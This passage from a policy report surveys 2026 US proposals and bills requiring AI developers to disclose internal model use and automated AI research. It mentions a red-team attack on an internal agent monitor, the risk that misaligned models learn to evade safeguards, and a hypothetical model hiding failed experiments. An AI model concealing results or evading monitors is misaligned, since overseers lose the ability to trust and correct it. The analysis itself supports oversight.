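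OpenAI has also supported efforts to create more assessors. Lehane endorsed California's SB 813, which would create a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks, although he preferred a federal system. On September 15 he backed the independent audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, a congressional bill. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment. The June blueprint had already proposed such a mandate, but not as part of a particular bill.

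### Google's industry-funded regulator

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. AI companies would fund it and a federal agency would supervise it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers, works similarly. A FARO could pay market salaries and write binding rules, and its board would include independent directors and industry representatives.

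In March 2025, Google asked for a national framework with no duty to disclose. In 2026, it wanted every frontier developer to publish and follow a safety framework, and noted that it had supported state laws requiring this. It was less forceful than OpenAI on state law, writing only that the federal government should ultimately take the lead on issues important to national security.

A company would have to join the FARO if it had developed a frontier model, whether or not it had released one. At first, a frontier model would mean one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Google wanted to replace that threshold with a test of whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model's ability to do AI research would not count, though the largest developers would probably qualify anyway.

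Most of the duties that follow concern release. Before releasing a materially new model, a developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its own framework and tested the model properly. The framework would have to explain how the company protects unreleased weights and responds to serious incidents, but Google did not propose requiring it to explain how staff use unreleased models, so the company would have nothing to attest about a model like Model 2.

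Annual audits could reveal more, but Google proposed strict limits on them, partly to protect companies' intellectual property. Auditors would read a predefined set of documents "such as model cards" to check whether a company had followed its framework. An internal model may not have a model card, and an auditor who sees only those documents might never learn that the model exists. The company could address any problems before the auditor finalized the report, which would then go confidentially to the FARO.

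It is unclear whether Google wanted the audits to be mandatory. The blueprint includes them among the elements of a meaningful safety policy, but Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called them "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026).

Google also wanted developers to notify the government of models that advance the state of the art in sensitive national security areas, and to give the government early access to those models. The wording does not mention release, so this might cover an unreleased model with exceptional hacking ability, although "early" suggests that other users will get access later. A model that excelled only at AI research would probably not be covered.

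The FARO could fill some of these gaps, because its standards would cover how companies build and test models as well as how they deploy them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), an advocacy group, wants the federal government to require every developer's framework to meet minimum standards, one of which could require developers to describe their internal use. Google would leave substantive standards until later, and industry representatives on the FARO's board would help decide them.

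### Hassabis's standards body

Three weeks after Google's blueprint appeared, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a stricter system in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. A standards body, also based on FINRA, would test models itself. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. OpenAI's blueprint gave CAISI no power to require this. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

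Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by mid-July, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before public release. It also reported that all three executives had proposed bodies that could limit access to dangerous systems, which does not match OpenAI's June blueprint. Their agreement concerned release, so it did little to settle what a company should disclose about models it does not release.

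Hassabis named "recursively self-improving systems" as a future danger, and he thought the standards body might one day coordinate a slowdown in development. But Fortune (2026) described the eventual requirement as covering models that a company wants to distribute in the United States. A developer could agree to a slowdown but keep improving models internally without releasing them, and the standards body would receive no reports showing that it had done so.

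## Proposals to disclose how far AI research is automated

Officials who wanted to enforce a slowdown would need to know how much of a company's research is automated. No state law requires developers to disclose this, and OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint left CAISI to work out how to measure it. Between January and August 2026, four groups of researchers and advocates published lists of what developers should report. The groups largely agree on what to measure, but not on whether the law should require the figures or who should see them.

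### What the CSET workshop would track

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on automated AI research with participants from frontier developers, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues reported the results in *When AI Builds AI* in January 2026. They found that California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice do little to show how far companies have automated their research. Outsiders depend almost entirely on the patchy information that companies volunteer. Companies have little reason to spend money collecting the data, some of it is commercially sensitive, and a company looking for investors may publish only the facts that support its pitch.

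The participants disagreed about where automation would lead. Some expected AI to take over one research task after another, with each improvement speeding up the next, until research goes a thousand times faster than people could alone. Others expected the tasks that AI can't do to limit the overall pace. If AI did half of the work instantly, for example, research would go only twice as fast until someone automated the other half. People might also keep finding new kinds of work that only they can do.

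New data may not settle whether AI progress will plateau or explode. Someone who expects a plateau can attribute a rising share of automated tasks to AI finishing the easy ones, while someone who expects an explosion can blame AI's failure at a task on clumsy software tools and expect the next version to fix them. The participants still thought the data worth collecting, because research could otherwise speed up enormously inside a company without anyone outside noticing until the resulting systems were in use.

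Toner and colleagues recommend tracking general abilities, such as completing tasks that take people months, and scores on benchmarks of AI research. They arrange research tasks on a ladder, from engineering through running experiments and generating ideas to setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. Benchmarks can give early warning, since a model can usually do a task before a company relies on it to do so, but they don't reflect real working conditions. For that, the report turns to signs from inside the companies:

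- how a company divides its research spending among staff, AI agents, computing and data
- whom it hires and lays off
- how large and sophisticated the tasks are that it gives to AI, and how often people review or correct the work
- whether researchers keep moving to new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones
- how far its internal models are ahead of its released ones
- how fast its training methods are improving
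- what its researchers think is happening.

These signs lag behind events and are hard to collect consistently. Toner and colleagues rated the speed of improvement and researchers' impressions as especially valuable and feasible to collect now. A company can measure improvement by the amount of computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. If a new method halves that amount, the company gets twice as much from its computers, and outsiders could track whether such doublings were becoming more frequent.

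Toner and colleagues list several options, though the workshop did not produce firm recommendations. One is a two-tier system in which companies would give the government detailed information and the public a more general report. The government could request the information or require it, perhaps under the Defense Production Act. They also suggest protecting employees who report alarming conduct that is legal.

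Some participants who had worked in government praised companies' willingness to share information informally, though such sharing does not inform the public. Toner and colleagues caution that a strict legal duty could give company lawyers more say over what officials hear. Lawyers already reviewed the companies' answers for METR's voluntary Frontier Risk Report, however, which weakens this concern. A more serious concern is that a law might keep requiring a measure long after it had stopped being useful, since the best ways to measure automation change as fast as the research does.

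### How three of the indicators work

The share of research tasks that AI completes without help depends on which tasks the company counts. Suppose researchers have 1,000 tasks of similar length each quarter. In the first quarter, they give 200 to agents, which finish 92 unaided. The success rate is 46 percent, but the agents have done only about 9 percent of the work. In the next quarter, the researchers are more ambitious and give the agents 600 tasks, of which they finish 240 unaided. The success rate falls to 40 percent, while the agents' share of the work rises to 24 percent. Readers need both figures, and confusing them would be badly misleading.

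Computing is easier to count, because companies keep records of who uses their chips. But an agent might use $50 of computing to write the code for an experiment and then start a training run that costs $50,000, and a figure for spending on running agents would include only the $50. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing the computing used for experiments designed mainly by AI with the computing used for experiments designed mainly by people. This would show how far a company trusts AI to decide which experiments are worth running, although someone would have to decide how to classify an experiment that a researcher and an agent planned together.

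To show how much control people keep, a company could report the share of AI-written changes to its training code that an expert checks before they take effect. This rate means little unless the company also describes how it reviews the code. Suppose agents write 1,000 changes a day and ten engineers review them all. The company can truthfully report that people review every change, but each engineer has less than five minutes per change. A lower rate could be safer if the reviewers choose the riskiest changes and study them properly.

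### What to disclose about internal models

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) contains a more detailed list of questions for individual companies. It was written at MATS Research, a Berkeley program that trains AI safety researchers, for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML. The questions concern models that do "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes a developer's research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data, testing other models and doing safety research.

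Charnock and colleagues' definition applies whether or not customers can also use the model, so they would keep asking about a model like Claude Mythos Preview for as long as it did privileged work. Apollo Research's definition stopped covering that model once Anthropic's partners had access.

They sort the information into four categories and weigh the benefits and risks of disclosing each:

| Category | What the company would disclose | Benefit | Risk | Remedy |
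|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to released ones, their scores on research benchmarks, and their share of the computing used to run models internally | Outsiders can see how fast internal progress is | Rivals learn about strategy or a new training run, and may speed up | Publish rough figures or publish after a delay; give details to regulators or under confidentiality agreements |
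| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how much of their work on training code experts review | Outsiders can judge how far an error or sabotage could spread | Rivals learn about working methods; the company gets bad publicity | Publish a general summary; give details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors the models, how it has tried to defeat its own safeguards, and results of misalignment tests | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers or misaligned models learn how to evade the safeguards | Publish training methods; redact details of monitoring |
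| Governance | Prohibited uses, who has access, how the company responds to incidents and when it reviews its rules | Outsiders can judge the danger from insiders and the quality of internal controls | The company looks careless, or stops examining itself closely | Publish a summary; allow confidential reviews |

David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which shows the practical benefit of letting experts examine safeguards. He needed access that the company could not safely have given to everyone, which supports the recommendation to redact monitoring details. Training methods intended to make a model behave well are less sensitive, because knowing about them seldom helps anyone bypass a particular safeguard.

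The remedies protect a company's secrets better than they protect it from embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues concede that a summary can shield a company from bad publicity but not from a regulator who dislikes what it is doing. They reply that companies benefit from finding such problems early. That is true, but a company can find and fix a problem without telling anyone, so the benefit doesn't give it a reason to disclose what it finds.

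For companies that find the whole list too burdensome, Charnock and colleagues prioritize four disclosures. A company would report what concerning behavior it watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, what safeguards it has, and what share of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews. Only the last measures how people and AI divide the work, and it covers only the review of changes, so a company could make all four disclosures without revealing how much of its research AI does.

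Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if they significantly changed how they use their internal models. A section in a system card would be more convenient, but it could leave out research that did not contribute to the released model. To keep the work manageable, Charnock and colleagues borrow the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's idea of making each report as long as the change in risk requires. If little had changed, a company might need to do little more than confirm that its previous report still holds. It would always have to report new kinds of privileged work, even if it thought the risk unchanged. For example, it would have to report that a model that had only written code had begun to generate training data for its successor.

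Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders could have trouble checking what companies report. They think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can later hold a published statement against them. That seems optimistic, since a false statement about an internal model hurts the company only if someone finds out the truth. More convincingly, they suggest that the new reports could be checked through arrangements like the one for METR's Frontier Risk Report, in which four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

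### Voluntary figures and mandatory risk management

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to help build the tools to deliberately "pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, responded in August with 23 recommendations. It found good evidence that companies were moving rapidly towards full automation, but less evidence about how much this would speed up AI progress or how dangerous it would be. Its first two recommendations are about getting more information.

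IFP recommends that companies and industry bodies publish figures on automation. Its list builds on CSET's, and the two are not independent, since Saif Khan, a fellow at IFP, co-wrote the CSET report. IFP adds a breakdown of how each company divides its computing among the stages of training, other research and serving customers. Officials would need something like this to enforce the limit on research computing that Kokotajlo favors. IFP also wants companies to estimate how much of their progress comes from more computing, better algorithms, better data and other sources. These estimates could help show whether a company's models improved faster because of automation or only because it had bought more chips.

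IFP prefers public disclosure because it wants outside experts to model the trends, publish their forecasts and do better research on alignment and security. It presents this as a return to an older norm. In 2020 OpenAI published the design, training recipe and data of GPT-3 in detail, and in 2022 Google published detailed results on how computing and data affect a model's abilities.

IFP argues that publishing general technical facts would not change who is ahead, because leading companies in the United States and China probably already know them. It considers figures on a particular company's automation more sensitive, but argues that the extraordinary public interest in them outweighs the commercial cost. It makes an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies do not know about.

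However, IFP asks employees to press their own leaders to publish these figures and does not want the law to require them. Under its second recommendation, Congress would require incident reports, whistleblower protections, published model specifications and disclosure of how companies manage the risks of automated research. A company would not have to reveal how much automated research it does.

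Stopping at voluntary disclosure is odd if the figures matter as much as IFP believes. The companies with the most to hide could keep quiet, while those that published would bear the commercial cost alone. The best argument for a voluntary approach, made in the CSET report, is that a law could lock in measures that soon become useless. But Congress could require disclosure in general terms and let an agency choose and update the measures.

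### Quarterly filings to the government

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes roughly this in its blueprint *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, also from August 2026. Developers would have to report on automation to the federal government, mostly in confidence. Charnock and colleagues name the blueprint's principal author, Iskandar Haykel, in their acknowledgements, so the two lists may share some ideas.

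The rules would apply to a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. Unlike California's revenue test, the spending test could cover a startup with no products, such as Safe Superintelligence. ARI defines "deployment" to include internal and external use, whereas Anthropic's 2025 proposal and OpenAI's blueprint leave the word's meaning unclear. Under ARI's definition, a model kept inside the company would still be subject to the safety standards and government examination.

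Every developer's safety framework would have to cover automated research, with tests, thresholds and planned responses. ARI proposes extra filings for this risk alone, because automated research could speed up every other danger and move faster than the government's reviews of its own standards. People also tend to supervise research less as AI does more of it, so good reporting will get harder to set up later. The filings would also help the government learn whether self-improvement is accelerating out of control or stalling.

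ARI borrowed the schedule from the reports that public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Developers would file every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they have automated their research. For example, a company that found its agents could now plan and run whole series of experiments, which its researchers used to do, could not wait until the next quarterly filing to tell the government. The quarterly filings are the more important safeguard, because the four-day rule depends on the company noticing a change and recognizing it as material, and gradual automation might never produce a single week in which anything material seemed to happen.

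Congress would set four broad categories of information, and the regulator would decide how to measure each. ARI wants the filings to rely on measures an examiner can check, such as the share of computing devoted to autonomous work. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work AI had replaced, but only as a supplement.

Developers would also report what share of autonomous work people examine, and whether the review amounts to meaningful oversight. ARI's test asks whether:

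- people can and do intervene before the AI's work becomes part of other research
- the amount and speed of the work leave a supervisor time to assess each action
- the supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe
- the review procedures keep people in control of decisions the AI makes on its own.

The engineers with five minutes for each change would probably fail this test, even though they review everything.

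The filings would be exempt from freedom of information requests. The public would get summaries, but only of the information on safety, testing and oversight, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public than the rest. The government would also publish an annual report combining the companies' figures. If a filing raised concerns, the regulator could examine the company's internal records or send an accredited outsider to do so. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements and missing records, but they could correct honest mistakes, and no truthful disclosure would be punishable in itself.

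ARI returned to the subject in October with a new framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The August blueprint already contained this requirement. The framework's timing is probably more important, because a task force under Jay Clayton, a former SEC chairman, was then shaping the government's relationship with AI developers.

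### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI began publishing such figures before any law required it to. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), it wrote that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It attributed this position to its June blueprint, although under the blueprint the measurements would go to CAISI.

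By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. Fortune (2026) described this as more than three days of "research output" per human day. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how long agents run. It equals 24.8 hours of running time, spread over many agents, for each eight-hour human day. An agent's running time counts toward the total whether or not it produces anything useful.

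OpenAI itself warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such measures, and that figures like the amount of code written are easy to collect but hard to interpret. For example, researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025. Some less formal evidence is more informative. Attendance fell at sessions where staff helped researchers with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them, apparently because people were asking agents instead. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what agents did.

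The September report also illustrates how figures on a single model can mislead regulators. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because it might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the computing used for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the workloads OpenAI studied. But researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. The total barely changed, but an official who saw only the Astra figures would have concluded that this research had slowed dramatically.

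OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on November 18, estimated that in October agents working without human help completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents completed 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

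These are success rates on the tasks that researchers gave to agents, so they do not mean that AI does 46 percent of OpenAI's research. The task lengths are estimates. For the September figures, OpenAI had an AI system judge whether each task succeeded, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If agents fail more often on tasks that are hard to judge, which seems likely, the true rate is lower.

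Spending on agents also rose quickly. At OpenAI's customer prices, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in the November report. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. OpenAI maintained, however, that people were still central to the work.

OpenAI's two reports cover a good part of what the independent groups asked for, but they leave out most of the information on control:

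| Indicator | Who proposed it | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| Size and success of tasks given to AI | Toner and colleagues, IFP | Success rates by length and kind of task |
| How often people intervene | Toner and colleagues, IFP | People stepped in on over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report |
| Overall speed of progress | Toner and colleagues, IFP | Counts of code and experiments, and a capability index |
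| Share of computing for autonomous work or AI-designed experiments | Toner and colleagues, IFP, ARI | Spending on agents, but no section on this share |
| Human review of AI-written changes | Charnock and colleagues, ARI | No section |
| Gap between internal and released models | Toner and colleagues, Charnock and colleagues, IFP | No section |

The missing figures on human review matter most. A rise from 23 to 46 percent could be reassuring or alarming, depending on how much of what agents add to the next model's training code is checked by experts. A success rate also doesn't show whether agents were working on a customer product or on the next frontier model. OpenAI chooses what to measure, so it could drop any of these figures next year if they became awkward.

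### Whether companies could game the figures

A company could easily manipulate most of the indicators without lying. It could split an eight-hour task into four two-hour ones, which are easier for agents, and report a higher success rate. It could have an employee approve each step with a click and no longer count the work as autonomous. It could also raise its review rate by having engineers skim everything.

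A company seeking investors would be tempted to overstate its automation, while one that feared regulation would be tempted to present its agents as ordinary tools. Public companies already favor good news in the kind of filing that ARI took as its model for reporting material changes. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, studied more than 7,800 of these filings that discussed AI and found about two-thirds overwhelmingly positive. Filings under ARI's proposal would be confidential, so companies could do little to impress investors with them, but they would still be tempted to understate automation.

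ARI's emphasis on records that an examiner can check is sensible. Several measures are harder to manipulate at once than one. If a company reports that agents do little on their own while its spending on them quadruples, an examiner would have good reason to question the report. The regulator could also change a measure once companies had learned to game it, provided it kept enough of the old series to show the trend.

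Outsiders can do some of the measurement themselves. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Bravansky and Mahamud, 2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group had better researchers, and the result does not depend on a developer's logs. But the pilot used only one task, and because it compared two AI models, it does not show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

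Another approach is to look for faster progress in public results. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), which METR published in August, includes records for seven long-running optimization problems, such as training a small language model as quickly as possible. AI had contributed to the records on two of them, but none of the seven showed a clear acceleration. Progress could have been faster in private, inside the companies that have the best models and most of the computing power. Public records and outside experiments are good checks on a company's claims about its tools, but they can't replace information about how it uses models nobody else has.

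### Public or confidential

The case for confidentiality is strongest for details that attackers or rivals could use. A description of how a company monitors its AI agents could help an attacker, and the exact division of computing among research projects could show a rival which ideas are working. Charnock and colleagues also worry that if a company announced a sudden shift of much of its computing to automated research, competitors might feel forced to do the same. Companies will probably share more of this information with officials who promise to keep it private.

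OpenAI evidently considers some company-wide totals safe for competitors to see, since it has published its success rates and its spending on agents. A company could publish the remaining totals a few months late, as Charnock and colleagues suggest for some information, when they would be less useful to rivals. The delay would not entirely remove the risk of a race, but rivals already learn a good deal from employees changing jobs, gossip and the companies' own boasts about automation.

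ARI's annual report would be a poor substitute for totals from each company. If four developers had each automated 30 percent of their research and a fifth developer had automated 80 percent, the average would be 40 percent, which would hide the company readers most needed to know about. Readers would also get the average up to a year late.

Confidential filings also make false figures harder to catch. Outsiders can't check a company's figures on its internal models, so its own researchers are the people most likely to spot a false one. If a company publishes that experts review 90 percent of the changes to its training code, the engineers who do the reviewing will know whether that is true and can report it if it isn't. Most of them will never see the figure if the company sends it only to a government office. The two-tier system from the CSET workshop would avoid this problem if the public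 tier included a few such figures for each company and only officials received the detail behind them.

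## Federal bills and White House measures in 2026

In 2026, members of Congress wrote several bills under which outsiders or the government would examine frontier models and officials could block dangerous ones. These powers would still depend on disclosure, because officials can't block a model they don't know about. As of December 5, 2026, none of the bills had become law.

### From a discussion draft to the FRONTIER Act

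In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. He traced Washington's new interest in the subject to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April. Before that, the Trump administration had mostly dismissed the national security risks and tried to preempt state laws.

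On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors introduced the draft's rules for frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post published soon afterwards, described the seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress on any subject.

### What officials and the public would learn

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, whether or not anyone outside the company can use them. Most of the disclosure duties apply to "large" developers, defined as those that, over the previous three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A startup with no revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence, would have to report serious incidents but would be exempt from the duties on internal use.

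The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so it could not extend the law to a more efficient successor model that fell below 10^26 FLOP.

The bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework explaining, among other things, how they decide whether to "internally utilize" a model. California's law requires this only for models that a company uses "extensively" internally, so the federal wording is stricter. However, the bill omits California's separate requirement to explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for frameworks and could add that one.

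The bill would require a report on a particular model only when the developer deploys it, and like the state laws, it defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Anthropic's Model 2 would therefore not need a report. A developer that gave a model to outsiders under confidentiality obligations for security reasons could also delay publishing its report, as long as the Under Secretary received the report on time. Anthropic might have been able to use this exception for Claude Mythos Preview.

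Information about unreleased models would go mainly to the government. Every three months, or on another schedule the Under Secretary accepts, a large developer would submit a confidential summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. State attorneys general could opt in to receive these summaries too. Each day a summary is late would count as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. The bill penalizes false statements in several other documents, including the public reports on deployed models, but not specifically in these summaries. Existing federal law already punishes people who knowingly lie to the government about something important.

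The FRONTIER Act's disclosure rules do not mention automated research. A developer that considered its research agents safe could leave out how much of its research they do, as it could under the state laws.

The bill's incident rules are stronger than California's. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. Any unauthorized access to a model's weights would count, even if nobody was hurt, and so would any loss of control. The bill does not define loss of control, but the attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify. OpenAI did not know about that attack while it was happening, so the 72 hours would have started only when it learned enough to suspect an incident.

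### Outside assessments and emergency orders

The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organization. The Under Secretary would license these organizations, which could see unredacted records, question staff and examine the company's systems. The bill expressly includes risks from internal use in their work.

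An assessor would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not soften the findings before officials saw them. Within 30 days, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy. Officials who thought the redactions too broad could have the Under Secretary review them. Readers could then see an outside assessment of the dangers from models the company had never announced, which no state law guarantees. The Illinois law has an auditor check whether a company follows its own plan, and the federal assessor would also judge whether the plan is good enough.

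"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that faster research has enormous benefits that justify a good deal of risk. Assessors would have some reason to resist such arguments, because they could lose their licenses for approving inadequate safeguards. But they would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of willful misconduct.

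If new abilities or other information made an earlier assessment wrong, the assessor would have seven days to send a supplemental report to the government and the developer. The developer would not have to publish it. The assessor would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce to any imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then issue an order suspending or restricting the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model. The order could apply only to particular uses, for example by barring a company from using a model to train its successor while letting customers keep using the existing model. It would take effect as soon as the company received it, whereas under Anthropic's October draft bill the government would first have to persuade a court. The Secretary would have to give written reasons and consult the Under Secretary, but could act even if the Under Secretary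 disagreed. This process would let the government move quickly, but would leave the final decision with a political appointee.

In the earlier example, staff start using an unreleased research model on February 1 and catch it hiding failed experiments in March. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have 72 hours to report this if the deception showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. The next quarterly summary should cover the risks of using the model. If the assessor's next regular report came at the end of July, the public could read a redacted version by the end of August, almost seven months after staff began using the model.

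Developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks. The Under Secretary would have about six months to write rules for licensing assessors, and the largest developers would have to hire an assessor within a year of the first suitable license. The channel for confidential summaries would be due within six months, so officials could learn about internal models well before the public did.

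### The SAFE AI Act draft

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, wanted the government to do the testing itself. They published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on November 19. A news release carried by Targeted News Service dates the draft text to December 2.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models "before internal or external deployment". Models would have to meet government safety standards. The draft would therefore cover a model before its release, and officials would learn about it before most of the company's staff could use it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the first notice might come three months later.

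It is less clear how much the public would learn. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promised mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting and "increased transparency", but not public reports on internal models. Maloy wanted companies to show they had done their homework before their systems "go into wide use". That phrase could mean use by customers or by a company's whole staff, so the draft's explicit reference to internal deployment matters.

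The draft also addresses automated research more directly than any earlier federal bill. Under the passages Hashim and colleagues quote, CAISI could require a developer to "specify ... and adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

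To enforce a limit on growth, CAISI would have to measure a company's best internal model at least twice on the same scale, and the scale would have to keep working as models improved. Model 2 had outgrown Anthropic's most concrete tests, which suggests that this will be hard. A limit on inputs would be easier to check because companies record their computing use. It could resemble Kokotajlo's proposed cap on the share of computing used for research. A rule on human oversight would require something like the figures on expert review that Charnock and colleagues wanted companies to report. In each case, officials would need regular information about internal work, even if the law never required companies to publish it.

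The power to stop a model may cover less than the testing does. Hashim and colleagues describe the Commerce Secretary's ordinary power as one to block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous. If it covers only releases, the developer's staff could still use a model that failed its test, unless the safety standards or an emergency order prevented this. The emergency power would start almost immediately. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would give them a financial reason to watch models during testing as well as after release.

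Most of the other measures would not start until 18 months after passage, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem. If Congress passed the draft at the end of January 2027, these measures would start at the end of July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for a fully automated AI researcher. The delay would give CAISI time to hire evaluators and write standards, but companies could report on their internal models much sooner. Congress could bring the reporting duties forward without changing the rest of the schedule.

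### MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the same week as the SAFE draft. It would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would rely on independent verification organizations to evaluate models. Hashim and colleagues credit only the SAFE draft with directly addressing recursive self-improvement, so the MONITOR Act probably adds little on automated research. A company would also have no reason to apply for a license for a model it does not release.

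Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan has said they are still talking. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws, unlike the draft Trahan and Obernolte circulated in June. If one of them passed, California, New York and Illinois could keep collecting their own summaries of internal risk.

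| | Who examines models | How far it covers internal use | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed private assessors | Confidential summaries, outside assessments and emergency orders | Introduced July 23 |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Independent verification organizations | The July version's rules are the starting point | Published without Obernolte as a sponsor |
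| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Testing before internal deployment; possible limits on automated research | Discussion draft, not introduced |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | The license applies to release | Introduced in the Senate |

In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) reported for Semafor on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce another AI safety bill the following week. This bill is not among the three that Hashim and colleagues considered serious contenders in December.

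*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, none of which had reached the House floor by September 17. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins in January will lapse and must be reintroduced. Democrats will control the new Congress, so the SAFE draft and Trahan's revision may have better prospects next year than in the remaining weeks of this Congress.

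### What the White House does without a new law

The Trump administration has acted without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues write that Schiff's licensing system would in effect formalize the administration's current approach, which means that developers already need something close to official approval before they release an advanced model. This is a large change from July 2025, when the administration's AI Action Plan gave developers no new disclosure duties.

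Like a license for release, this approach requires a developer to deal with the government if it wants to sell a model, but may not if it keeps its best model for research. The public also doesn't learn much from negotiations between a company and officials unless one of them publishes the results.

A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors, much earlier than any of the bills could require. Whether this helps with internal use will depend on what the auditors can access. They could find problems that nobody outside the company would otherwise notice if they are allowed to examine unreleased models and the records of research agents, but could miss those problems if they read only the documents for released models, as in Google's blueprint. The public would benefit directly only if the auditors' findings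 were published, as the FRONTIER Act would require for its assessments.

### Whether disclosure is enough

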